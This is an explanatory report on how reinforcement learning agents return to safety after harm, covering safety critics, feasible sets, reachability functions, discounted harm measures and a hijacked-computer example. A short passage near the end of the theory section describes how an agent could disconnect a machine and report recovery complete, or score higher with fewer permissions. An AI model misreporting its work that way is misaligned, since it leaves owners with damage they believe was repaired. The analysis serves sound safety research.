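# Recovering from harmful states: how reinforcement learning agents can return to safety in ways people accept

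## The recovery problem and the terms needed to state it

The recovery problem in reinforcement learning and control theory is how to bring an agent back to safety when it has reached a harmful state or is about to reach one. An agent here is anything that chooses a series of actions, such as a walking robot or a program that operates a computer. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Control theory is an older field that studies how to steer a system, usually with a mathematical model of its behavior.

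*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that contains most of the difficulty. A user asks an agent, a language model that clicks and types on a real machine, to download a routine software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server, and it now sends out a malicious update signed with a stolen certificate. The agent installs the update, and the computer joins a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and helps flood a target with traffic. Every step looked safe because the agent used the right server and installed a signed file, so a safeguard that inspects actions before they run would have had no reason to block any of them.

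The agent's best next step is not obvious. It could disable the network adapter and kill the malicious process, which stops the traffic quickly. It could roll back the update and run an antivirus sweep, or restore the whole system from the last trusted backup. It could also wipe the disk, reinstall the operating system, change every password and check the other computers on the network. Any of these may end the attack, but they differ in how long they take and how much of the user's own work is lost along with the malware.

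### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the hijacked computer, it includes the files on the disk, the running processes and the network connections. An *action* is one thing the agent can do, such as a click or a keystroke. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next, and a transition function T gives the state s′ = T(s, a) that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Li and colleagues use this form, in which each action in a given state has a single outcome. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each possible next state a probability, which suits robots with imprecise motors.

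An agent rarely sees the whole state. It sees an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a web page. In the update case, the true state included a compromised server that the observation did not show. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) includes this gap between state and observation in its model of language-model agents, which choose actions from an internal summary of what they have observed so far.

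A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in a given state. The agent follows its *task policy* to pursue its ordinary goal, here keeping the software up to date, and switches to its *recovery policy* to return to safety. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy from some starting state, such as every click between the hijacked machine and the cleaned one.

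Each step of a trajectory has a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost*, which measures harm or burden. An engineer might give the agent a reward of 1 when an update finishes and a cost of 1 for every minute in which the machine sends attack traffic. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards and costs count relative to present ones. The total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and costs add up in the same way. If each step lasts a minute, a minute of attack traffic ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as a minute now when γ is 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ is 0.99.

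Work on safety commonly keeps cost separate from reward, although it would be simpler to subtract the cost from the reward and let the agent maximise the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, that it may be unacceptable even during training, and that a smooth numerical penalty may fail to represent it. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, state it as a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most C. A limit on an expected total still tolerates occasional harm, and under some versions a very safe step can offset a dangerous one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) prevents this offsetting by counting,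 at each step, only the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold, so a step below the threshold counts as zero.

### Harmful states and the safe set

A *harmful state* is one in which a defined harm has already occurred or the agent is breaking a safety constraint. The *safe set* contains the states in which no defined harm is present now. Both terms depend on how harm is defined. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) expresses each constraint as a function of the state that is zero or negative when the state satisfies it. Its safe set contains the states that satisfy every constraint. This works well for quantities such as the gap between a car and an obstacle.

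A hijacked computer fits less neatly. Li and colleagues assume a harm classifier, a separate program that labels each state harmful or safe, and treat its labels as correct so that they can study recovery on its own. This is a large assumption in the update case, because whatever hid the malicious update from the agent may well hide the botnet traffic too. They also count a state as safe once the agent has mitigated the original harm "to the extent possible". Some allowance like this is unavoidable, because cleaning the computer cannot restore the hours the flooded target has already lost. But it means two people could agree on everything that happened to the machine and still disagree about whether the recovery is complete.

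The safe set includes every state that is not harmful now, even if harm can no longer be avoided. The *feasible set* includes only the states from which some policy can avoid harm from now on. A car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from a wall is in the safe set but not the feasible set. A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can reach the feasible set. Pandya and colleagues use "safe set" to mean what this report calls the feasible set.

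### Two problems under one name

Researchers use "recovery" for two problems. In a *preventive override*, the recovery policy takes control before any harm occurs. In *recovery after harm*, the agent acts to undo, contain or lessen harm that has occurred.

The system of Thananjeyan and colleagues is a preventive override. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and a learned *safety critic* estimates the chance that taking it in the current state will lead to harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the proposed action with the recovery policy's action. Their opening example is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. The override is meant to keep the carton upright. If the carton tips over anyway, a person has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can go on learning, so the human does the recovery after harm.

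Later work still uses "recovery" for steps taken before harm occurs. *RECREG* (2026) uses "recovery-based shielding" for a method that replaces risky actions in advance, and Pandya and colleagues use "recovery" for correcting a language-model agent before a collision or a bankruptcy. Li and colleagues use the term for what happens after the harm.

The two problems also differ as mathematics. An override starts inside the safe set and succeeds by never leaving it: Thananjeyan and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the discounted probability of a violation at or below a threshold. Recovery after harm starts outside. Li and colleagues look for the policy that maximises the expected value of R(τ), a score for the whole trajectory τ, on condition that the last state lies in the safe set. Tools built for the first problem can be useless for the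 second, and the safety critic in *Recovery RL* is an example. It obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 if it does not, γ is a discount factor reserved for risk, and E takes the average over what may happen next. Put c = 1 and the second term vanishes, leaving Q = 1 whatever the agent does. On a hijacked computer such a critic would rate killing the malicious process no better than leaving it running. It has no way to rank the routes back.

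The equation takes this form because of a convention in training. Reinforcement learning often divides an agent's experience into episodes, and many robot experiments end the episode at the first violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues do so throughout, and they leave settings where a violation is not catastrophic to future work. Sun and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that an agent need not learn how to proceed after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. Stopping early also saves training time, because the algorithm gathers no samples from regions the finished policy should never enter. The argument is hard to fault for ideal policies, but it does not help the agent in the update case, which reached a harmful state without making a choice that looked wrong at the time.

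Work on legged robots shows the drawback of this convention. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) observe in *CaT* that if every violation ends the episode, an agent "does not learn anything" in the states that violate a constraint. For a four-legged robot, they instead reduced all future rewards in proportion to the size of the violation, so that a robot slightly over a torque limit still gains by coming back under it. In simulation on flat ground, with more than 60 constraints, training with plain termination earned no reward. With the graded reduction, the robot learned to follow its speed commands and spent about 0.5% of the time over a torque limit. This is a modest kind of recovery, since the robot only has to correct a small excess of torque.

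Falls are harder to recover from. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that 26 of the 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency, included a fall, and that 25 of those falls required human help. Methods developed for walking were a poor starting point for getting up, which has no regular rhythm, involves contact with more than the feet and makes rewards harder to design. Locomotion experiments typically end the episode when the robot's body falls below a set height. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, dropped that rule because their robot had to hit the ground to learn to rise from it. They also switched off its motors for up to a second at the start of an episode, so that it fell freely before regaining control. *Robust and Generalized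 Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a compromise in which each simulated environment has a 15% chance of becoming a recovery environment, where the robot starts in a random pose and has a limited time to stand up before a reset.

A robot that is good at getting up is not necessarily good at staying up either. Xu and colleagues collected human demonstrations that all contained a complete fall, and they expected a robot trained only on these to treat every wobble as a fall. They therefore spliced together extra trajectories in which the robot catches its balance.

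Research on overrides is still relevant to recovery after harm, because the two share methods and because how a robot falls affects how it can get up. But when an experiment stops at the first violation, a low violation rate is evidence about staying safe and doesn't show what the robot would do after a fall.

### Learning a score from people's choices

The score R(τ) has to reflect what people want from a recovery, and few people could write that down as a formula. Many can look at two recoveries and pick the better one. A *reward model* is a model trained on people's choices between pairs of options to score new options. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the options A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

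P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded choice raises the score of the chosen option relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model had given the rejected option a high probability. A score has meaning only relative to other scores. The model also assumes a single scale for everybody. If half of the people asked would disconnect the hijacked computer and the other half would wipe it, the two options get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared which the agent chose.

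Asking people to compare complete recordings of clicks and keystrokes would be very expensive, so Li and colleagues trained their reward model on choices between *recovery plans*, written descriptions of the steps an agent would take to repair a harm. A plan can read well and still fail when the agent carries it out, so a high score for the plan is only indirect evidence that the trajectory will repair the harm well.

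### Three questions

The owner of the hijacked computer still has three questions to settle. The first is whether the agent can return to a safe state at all, which may be impossible if the malware has locked it out or infected the backup. The second is what harm the recovery would cause or allow. Restoring an old backup may erase a week's work, while a slower, gentler clean-up may leave the machine attacking others in the meantime. The third is which safe state to return to. Disconnecting the computer from the network and reinstalling its operating system both remove it from the botnet, but an owner with a deadline that afternoon may choose differently from one with customer records on the disk. The evidence on these questions comes from mathematical theory, experiments on simulated and physical robots, studies of what people prefer, tests with language-model agents and records of systems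 in real use.

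## Theory: which states count as safe, and from which a return is possible

Suppose the car heading for a wall at motorway speed is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is about 56 metres here. If it is 10 metres from the wall, it will crash about a third of a second later at 27 metres per second, even with the brakes fully on. That state is therefore safe now but outside the feasible set.

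If the driver can only brake, the feasible set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is greater than v²/16, where v is the speed. At ten metres from the wall, the speed must be below about 12.6 metres per second.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar case to argue that only the feasible set can support a lasting guarantee of safety. Each policy has its own feasible set, which contains the states from which that policy never breaks the constraint. The largest of these is called simply "the feasible set". A timid driver who never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs 112 metres to stop. At 80 metres this driver will crash, although a driver who brakes hard would not.

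An agent often judges danger by its own performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, decides that they are dangerous and so never learns to drive on them. They argue that the safety critic in *Recovery RL* has this flaw because it estimates the risk of following the task policy, which starts out untrained. Their critic instead estimates the risk of following the recovery policy. They prove that an ideal version permits every task policy that the older critic permits, and possibly more. This guarantee does not extend to a critic trained on limited data, which can let the agent enter states from which it cannot recover if it overrates the recovery policy.

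### Doomed, harmful and beyond return

A car that can no longer avoid a crash is not always at a dead end, because it may be able to drive on afterwards. If the car is ten metres from a wall and travelling at 13 metres per second, full braking slows it to 3 metres per second before it hits, and the driver can reverse and carry on with a dented bumper. At 30 metres per second, the crash may destroy the car. Zhang and colleagues would call both states dead ends, because they end every episode at the first violation and ignore anything that could happen after it. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) likewise uses the term for states that lead inescapably to death.

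"Recoverable" has a similarly narrow meaning in much of the control literature. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes how to adjust an existing driving policy so that the car returns to that policy's feasible set. It sorts the states outside this set into unsafe states, safe states from which the car cannot return, and recoverable states, from which a finite series of actions leads back. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also places all recoverable states inside the safe set. A hijacked computer would not count as recoverable under either definition, even if the agent could easily clean it.

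Viability theory is a branch of mathematics concerned with keeping systems within limits. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines the viability kernel of a set as the states from which the system can remain in the set, and the capture basin of a target as the states from which the system can reach that target in finite time. The feasible set is the viability kernel of the safe set. If each action has a single outcome, the dead ends are the states outside the capture basin of the feasible set.

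### The worst violation ahead

To find the feasible set, researchers give each state a number. Let h(s) measure how badly state s breaks the constraint, with zero or less meaning that it does not. The *reachability value function* is the worst violation along the trajectory, minimised over policies:

V(s) = min over policies of [ max over time t of h(sₜ) ]

If a painted line across the road replaces the wall, h can be the number of metres by which the car has passed the line. From 80 metres away at 30 metres per second, the best policy stops the car about 24 metres short, so V is −24. From 10 metres away at the same speed, the car overshoots by 46 metres even under the best policy, so V is 46. The feasible set contains the states where V is zero or negative.

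Yu and colleagues compute V from a recursive equation:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

The worst violation from now on is the larger of the present violation and the worst one that follows from the next state s′. The agent picks the action that makes this future violation as small as possible. An agent that always did this would be very cautious, and the car would brake a kilometre from the wall. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent needs its safest action only on the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue its task further inside.

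Solving the equation exactly takes a lot of computation. The usual method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, divides the state space into a grid and computes V at each point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), reports that engineers have used this method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions, such as positions and speeds. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points. Newer methods train a neural network to estimate V, and the survey lists one that handles 112 dimensions. However, the boundary of the feasible set then becomes an estimate too, and an error there could make a car brake too late.

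### When outcomes are uncertain

V assumes that each action has one certain outcome. With an icy road or a policy that chooses at random, almost any state has some chance of leading to harm. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the size of the worst violation with the probability of any violation. Their *reachability estimation function* φ(s) is the probability that a trajectory starting in s includes at least one harmful state. For a given policy it obeys

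φ(s) = max{ 1 if s is harmful and 0 otherwise, expected φ(s′) }

A state belongs to the policy's feasible set when φ(s) = 0.

The best possible φ has two definitions. The 2023 paper uses the φ of the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost, whereas the later survey uses the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve. The two can give different values. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of an accident with a cost of 100, and another has a 50% chance of a scratch with a cost of 1. Their expected costs are 10 and 0.5, so the 2023 paper's definition selects the second policy and gives φ = 0.5, while the survey's gives 0.1. If some policy avoids harm altogether, both definitions give 0. The calculations below use the survey's definition.

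Training usually adds a discount factor γ to the recursion so that the estimates converge, but the result is no longer a probability. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps away gets a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An engineer might read this as a 12% chance of harm when the chance is 100%. Zhang and colleagues address this through the threshold. If the outcome of every action is certain and every doomed state leads to harm within H steps, a threshold of γᴴ keeps the agent out of all doomed states. For H = 20, this threshold is also about 0.12.

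The larger problem for recovery is that φ, like the safety critic in *Recovery RL*, equals 1 at every harmful state, whether one click would repair the damage or repair is impossible. V has a related problem because it can never fall below the current violation. *FAITH* (2026) defines its feasible set through V and minimises peak harm everywhere outside that set. This makes sense for a car about to crash, but once the peak has passed, the objective does not favour a quick repair over no repair. Ganai and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising a discounted sum of costs outside the feasible set.

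### The chance of getting back

A second function can tell the harmful states apart. Let ρ(s) be the greatest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the feasible set from s. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study this quantity for any set of goal states, and they define a dead end as a state where it is zero. With the feasible set as the goal, the recursion is

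ρ(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible set, and otherwise the max over actions of expected ρ(s′)

Harm on the way does not stop the calculation. Consider a simplified version of the computer with the malicious update, which can be in four states with invented probabilities:

- *Clean*: there is no malware, and the agent can keep it that way.
- *Infected*: the malware is on the disk but has not started. If the agent removes it, the computer becomes clean with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the malware starts first. If the agent waits, it certainly starts.
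- *Hijacked*: the computer is attacking others. A clean-up attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, changes nothing with probability 0.3 and leads to a lock-out with probability 0.1. The agent can also wait, which changes nothing.
- *Locked*: the attack continues, and no action by the agent has any effect.

For the infected computer, removal gives φ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For the hijacked one, repeated clean-up attempts give ρ = 0.6 + 0.3ρ, so ρ = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The infected computer then has ρ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.857, or about 0.986.

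| State | Harmful now? | φ, lowest chance of harm from now on | ρ, greatest chance of reaching the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 0 | 1 |
| Infected | No | 0.1 | 0.986 |
| Hijacked | Yes | 1 | 0.857 |
| Locked | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Only ρ distinguishes the hijacked computer from the locked one. It also distinguishes the agent's options in the hijacked state. Both options have φ = 1, but waiting forever gives no chance of return, while cleaning up gives a 0.857 chance.

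More than one set of numbers can satisfy the recursion for ρ, a problem that Kolobov and colleagues examine in general form. If ρ is set to 1 for the hijacked computer, the equation holds, because waiting leads back to the same state, whose value is assumed to be 1. The agent then appears certain to recover by doing nothing. The correct solution is the smallest one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes how to find it by starting at 0 everywhere except the goal and applying the recursion repeatedly. The value for the hijacked computer then rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.78 and 0.834, approaching 0.857. Kolobov and colleagues instead allow any starting guess and add a step that detects and removes traps like the one created by waiting.

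The intermediate values, which are the chances of getting back within one, two or three attempts, are also useful because an owner rarely has unlimited time. *Recovery-based Shielding* includes a deadline in its definition. A backup policy must return the system, with high probability and within N steps, to a set of states where it can stay. If the owner of the hijacked computer demanded an 80% chance of return, two attempts would not be enough, but three would. A smaller N saves computing time but makes the method more conservative because it leaves less time for the return.

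When the transition probabilities are known, computing ρ is fairly quick. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that a linear program finds it in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The main difficulty is usually that nobody knows the probabilities. Few owners could say whether a clean-up succeeds 60% or 20% of the time against malware they have never seen.

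### Never giving up the way back

An agent could also avoid dead ends by never making a move that it cannot undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) turned this idea into a constraint on how an agent explores an unfamiliar environment. An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. In such an environment, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, so they could send the agent wherever it had been least often. The assumption fails for most physical machines, such as a helicopter that cannot take off again after a crash.

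Moldovan and Abbeel require less than full ergodicity. The agent leaves a home state and follows an outbound policy until someone recalls it at a random time. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability reflects both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. The rule excludes one-way moves unless the risk of not getting home is at most 1 − δ.

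Moldovan and Abbeel show that giving the agent a list of forbidden states and actions does not ensure safety in general, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can begin with the same action and differ only in what follows. The agent also needs to know which policy will return it to safety, not just that one exists. Suppose that one of two backups is clean, the agent cannot tell which, and restoring the infected one locks it out for good. A successful return policy exists, but the agent has only an even chance of picking it.

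Averaging over the possibilities is also unsafe. Suppose a door is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. In an averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. They turn each condition into a stage on the agent's route home, which the agent can pass only through a state whose value is true. Deciding whether the agent can get home then means solving the 3SAT problem. The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment, because the best return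 policy is easy to compute when the probabilities are known.

Their practical method replaces the exact probability of return with a lower bound, which it computes from the averaged model by subtracting a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. Any policy that meets the safety requirement under this bound is δ-safe, but the bound also rules out some δ-safe policies. In their grid-world tests, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

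The method was tested in simulation on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, with a rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. An explorer without the constraint soon got stuck in a crater. Learning was measured as the reduction in uncertainty about heights. Over 15,000 steps, the constrained rover learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain at a safety level of 0.98, and 11 times as much at 0.70. At a level of 1, it could not explore at all. A constraint based on the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint. The results come from a single map chosen to suit the problem, but they show that keeping a way back need not slow learning.

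Planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds for the unconstrained explorer. Since the rover replans after every step, 15,000 steps would take about a day of computing. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but for deterministic environments.

What the rule forbids also depends on how the designer describes a state. If a household robot's state is only its position, it can break a vase, drive home and still count as δ-safe. If the state includes the vase, the robot can't return to its earlier state after breaking it, so the rule treats the breakage like a fall into a crater. If the state includes everything, even the time and every line of a log file, no return is ever possible and the rule forbids the robot to move. The designer therefore has to decide which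 changes matter, which largely amounts to defining harm.

### How the definition of safe chooses the policy

All of these functions take the safe set as given. In Li and colleagues' example of a compromised computer, the choice of safe set can determine what the agent does. To illustrate, we can assign the four recovery options invented penalties that combine time, money and lost work: 2 for cutting the network connection, 8 for rolling back the update and running an antivirus sweep, 30 for restoring a trusted backup, and 100 for wiping the disk, reinstalling the system and changing every password. We assume that each option works as intended and that the agent takes the lowest-penalty option that ends in a safe state.

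| The computer is safe when | Options that achieve this | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| The attack traffic has stopped | All four | Cut the network (2) |
| The malware is gone | Roll back, restore, wipe | Roll back (8) |
| The system equals a trusted backup | Restore | Restore (30) |
| The attacker holds no working credentials | Wipe | Wipe (100) |

The lowest-cost acceptable option is different in each of the four cases, and the cost rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last. The exact costs hardly matter, because doubling any one of them leaves all four choices unchanged.

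A state can meet a later definition in the table without meeting every earlier one, so the table is not a scale from lax to strict. A wiped computer fails the third definition because its fresh system differs from the backup. A restored one fails the fourth because it still uses the stolen passwords. An owner who insisted on both definitions would find none of the four options acceptable, and the agent would have to restore the backup and change the passwords.

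Each definition also leaves something out. Under the first, a computer that still contains the malware counts as safe as long as it stays offline. It is also in the feasible set, because a policy of never reconnecting it prevents further attack traffic forever. Meeting the fourth definition has a high cost only because changing the passwords is part of wiping the disk. If the agent could change them separately from a clean device at a cost of 10, it would do only that, and the computer would keep attacking strangers.

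Li and colleagues describe safe states as those in which the system is "stable and operational" and the agent can carry out its intended task. This would exclude a computer that stays offline forever, at least if the task needs the internet. Yet they list disabling the network adapter as a recovery option, which makes sense as a first step but much less sense as a final state.

### Harm mitigated "to the extent possible"

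Li and colleagues' formal definition is more lenient, since it requires only mitigation "to the extent possible". This matters if, for example, the malware has copied a customer database and the attacker has published it. If "safe" meant that no outsider has the data, every state from then on would be a dead end and ρ would be zero everywhere. The search for the best trajectory that ends in a safe state would have no solution, and the agent would have no reason to prefer warning the customers to doing nothing. With the qualification, the agent can still reach a safe state by revoking access, changing the passwords and telling the people affected.

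But the phrase leaves open who must be able to carry out the mitigation. Among the limits of their approach, Li and colleagues mention damage that needs resources beyond the agent's capabilities, which suggests that they mean the agent. If so, whether a state counts as safe depends on what the agent can do. If an agent has permission to disable the network but not to restore backups, it can only disconnect an infected computer, so the offline, infected computer counts as safe. If the agent could also restore backups, the same computer in the same condition would count as harmful.

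Under this definition, a weak agent could record a higher success rate than a strong one while leaving more damage behind, and an administrator could raise the rate by taking permissions away. An agent that deleted the only backup by mistake would also have less left to do to reach a safe state. If every action has a certain outcome, as Li and colleagues assume, and the number of states is finite, there are no dead ends, because the best state the agent can reach always counts as safe. Their evaluation mostly avoids this problem by asking people which of two recoveries is better, which doesn't require a fixed standard of safety. But reporting how often an agent succeeds, or deciding when it may stop, does require one.

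One remedy is to define what is possible by what someone other than the agent could do, such as a competent technician with full access to the machine. The published database would still not count against the agent, since no technician could retrieve it either, but an unused backup would. Dead ends then reappear, and they can show when the agent needs help. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for one policy, from which that policy never reaches the goal, from a dead end for all policies. Whether a state is a dead end for all policies depends on which actions are available. For a hijacked computer whose backups the agent cannot open, ρ might be 0 with the agent's actions and 0.95 with the technician's. Under the fixed standard, this gap is a reason for the agent to disconnect the machine and call the technician. Under the standard that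 depends on the agent, the agent could disconnect the machine and report that the recovery was complete.

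## Theory: how the measure of cost changes the route back

Suppose a robot arm has pinned a person's hand to a table and is pressing 5 newtons harder than its safety limit allows. It can hold still and keep pressing forever, or it can turn its wrist, which raises the excess to 8 newtons for one time step and then frees the hand for good. Almost anyone would want the robot to turn its wrist, but whether it does depends on how its designer measures harm over time.

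### Peak harm and total harm

RCRL, a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues, gives an agent different objectives inside and outside the feasible set. Inside, the agent maximises reward without ever breaking the constraint. Outside, a violation is unavoidable, so the agent ignores reward and minimises V, the worst violation along the trajectory. Holding still has V = 5 and turning the wrist has V = 8, so the robot keeps the hand pinned. Newer work takes the same approach, including *FAITH* and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which trains agents on recorded data.

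Now suppose turning the wrist takes an excess of only 4 newtons. Both options then have V = 5, so freeing the hand at once scores the same as never freeing it. Ganai and colleagues criticise RCRL for letting an agent commit unlimited violations as long as none exceeds the peak. They add that V gives a weak training signal. If a change makes the path safer without lowering its peak, V stays the same at every state before the peak.

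Their own method, RESPO, minimises the discounted sum of violations outside the feasible set. In the original example, with 8 newtons for one step, the sums are

hold still: 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ)

turn the wrist: 5 + 8γ

Turning the wrist has a lower total than holding still whenever γ is above 0.375. At γ = 0.9, the total is 12.2 for turning and 50 for holding still, so the robot lets go.

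A slower release can reverse the result. If the wrist needs n steps at 8 newtons, turning has the lower total cost only when γⁿ is above 0.375. With ten steps and γ = 0.9, turning costs 51.9 and holding still costs 50, so the hand stays pinned. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 66 and 100, so the robot releases the hand. An engineer who picks a discount factor to make training converge may therefore also be deciding how long a release can take before the robot stops attempting it.

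The weakness of minimising total harm is that it can allow a very high peak. With γ = 0.9 and a one-step release, the robot will turn its wrist whenever the turn exceeds the force limit by less than 50 newtons. A single squeeze at 49 newtons over the limit might break a finger that steady pressure would only have bruised. Peak harm is the better measure when the damage depends on the greatest force, as it often does in collisions. A designer could also minimise total harm and set a separate ceiling on the force.

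When the algorithm in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* estimates that every available action could lead to harm, it ignores the safety costs and maximises reward. The paper assumes that each episode starts in a state from which the agent can avoid harm, so a well-trained agent should rarely need this rule. Under the rule, a robot arm that had already pinned someone's hand would carry on with its task.

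### When the agent is sure to return

Ganai and colleagues prove that minimising total harm brings an agent back to safety under certain conditions. Every action must have a single outcome, the agent must have unlimited time, some policy must reach its own feasible set in a finite number of steps, and γ must be close enough to 1. The optimal policy then also reaches its feasible set in a finite number of steps (Proposition 2), with the lowest discounted sum of violations that any policy can achieve.

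The proof compares the cost of returning with the cost of staying away. If the way back includes k steps of violation, none larger than H_max, returning costs at most H_max(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which never exceeds k × H_max. An agent that never returns must go on committing violations. If each is at least H_min and consecutive violations are at most w steps apart, their total is at least H_min × γʷ/(1 − γʷ). This grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so staying away costs more than returning when γ is close enough to 1. For the pinned hand, k = 2, H_max = 8, H_min = 5 and w = 1, and these bounds guarantee a release for γ above about 0.74. The exact threshold was 0.375, so the bounds give a higher threshold than this case needs.

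The proof also needs a smallest violation greater than zero. One always exists when the number of states is finite, but a force can take any value. Suppose the excess halves at every step while the arm holds still. The total then never exceeds 10, and holding still beats turning the wrist at every discount factor, even though the excess never reaches zero. This exception matters little, because the excess soon becomes negligible. A more serious restriction is that the proposition concerns the optimal policy, whereas Ganai and colleagues show only that their training algorithm converges to a locally optimal one.

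When outcomes are uncertain, RESPO weights its two objectives by φ(s), the chance of harm from state s under the safest policy. The agent maximises

(1 − φ(s)) × expected total reward − φ(s) × expected total harm

and must also keep the expected harm at zero with probability 1 − φ(s). For the infected computer in the previous section, φ was 0.1, so reward has a weight of 0.9 and harm a weight of 0.1. For the hijacked computer φ was 1, and only harm counts.

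The guarantee of return does not hold here. Suppose the hijacked computer has the same chances of a clean-up or a lock-out as before, and the attack traffic costs 1 per step, or 10 per step after a lock-out because the malware can then use the whole connection. At γ = 0.9, leaving the computer alone has a total cost of 10, while trying to clean it costs 13.7 on average. The agent therefore does nothing, although trying to clean the computer would give it an 86% chance of getting back. Raising γ doesn't change this, because doing nothing has a lower total cost at every discount factor in this example. Doing nothing may be the right decision, given how bad a lock-out is. But an agent that minimises expected harm won't always try to return to safety, so a designer who wants it to return has to build that in.

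### Putting a price on a dead end

A cost measure can account for the risk of dead ends by attaching a penalty to them. Suppose an agent can return to safety by a route that always works and costs 10, or by a faster route that costs 2 but has a 5% chance of ending in a dead end. If a dead end carries a penalty D, the faster route costs 2 + 0.05D on average, which is less than 10 when D is below 160.

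Kolobov and colleagues recommend a finite penalty when failure has a price, such as the cost of a ticket for a concert that the agent fails to reach. But a simple penalty can make a state with a slim chance of return look worse than a dead end. Suppose the penalty, D, is 100, and the only available action costs 1.01, succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. Trying costs 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01 on average, which is more than the 100 for having failed already. They therefore let the agent give up, at a cost of D, whenever its expected cost would be at least D. They prove that this is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and always reaches the goal. For the owner of a hijacked computer, that action could be a call to a technician, provided the technician can always repair the machine, and D would be the technician's fee plus the cost of the wait.

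For some failures, no finite penalty is acceptable. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers who might die on Mount Everest. If the penalty is infinite, any policy that risks failure has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank policies when all of them carry some risk. Their rule for such cases is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal and to compare costs only between policies with the same chance. In the example above, the agent takes the certain route, and would do so even if that route cost ten million or the risk on the fast route were one in a billion.

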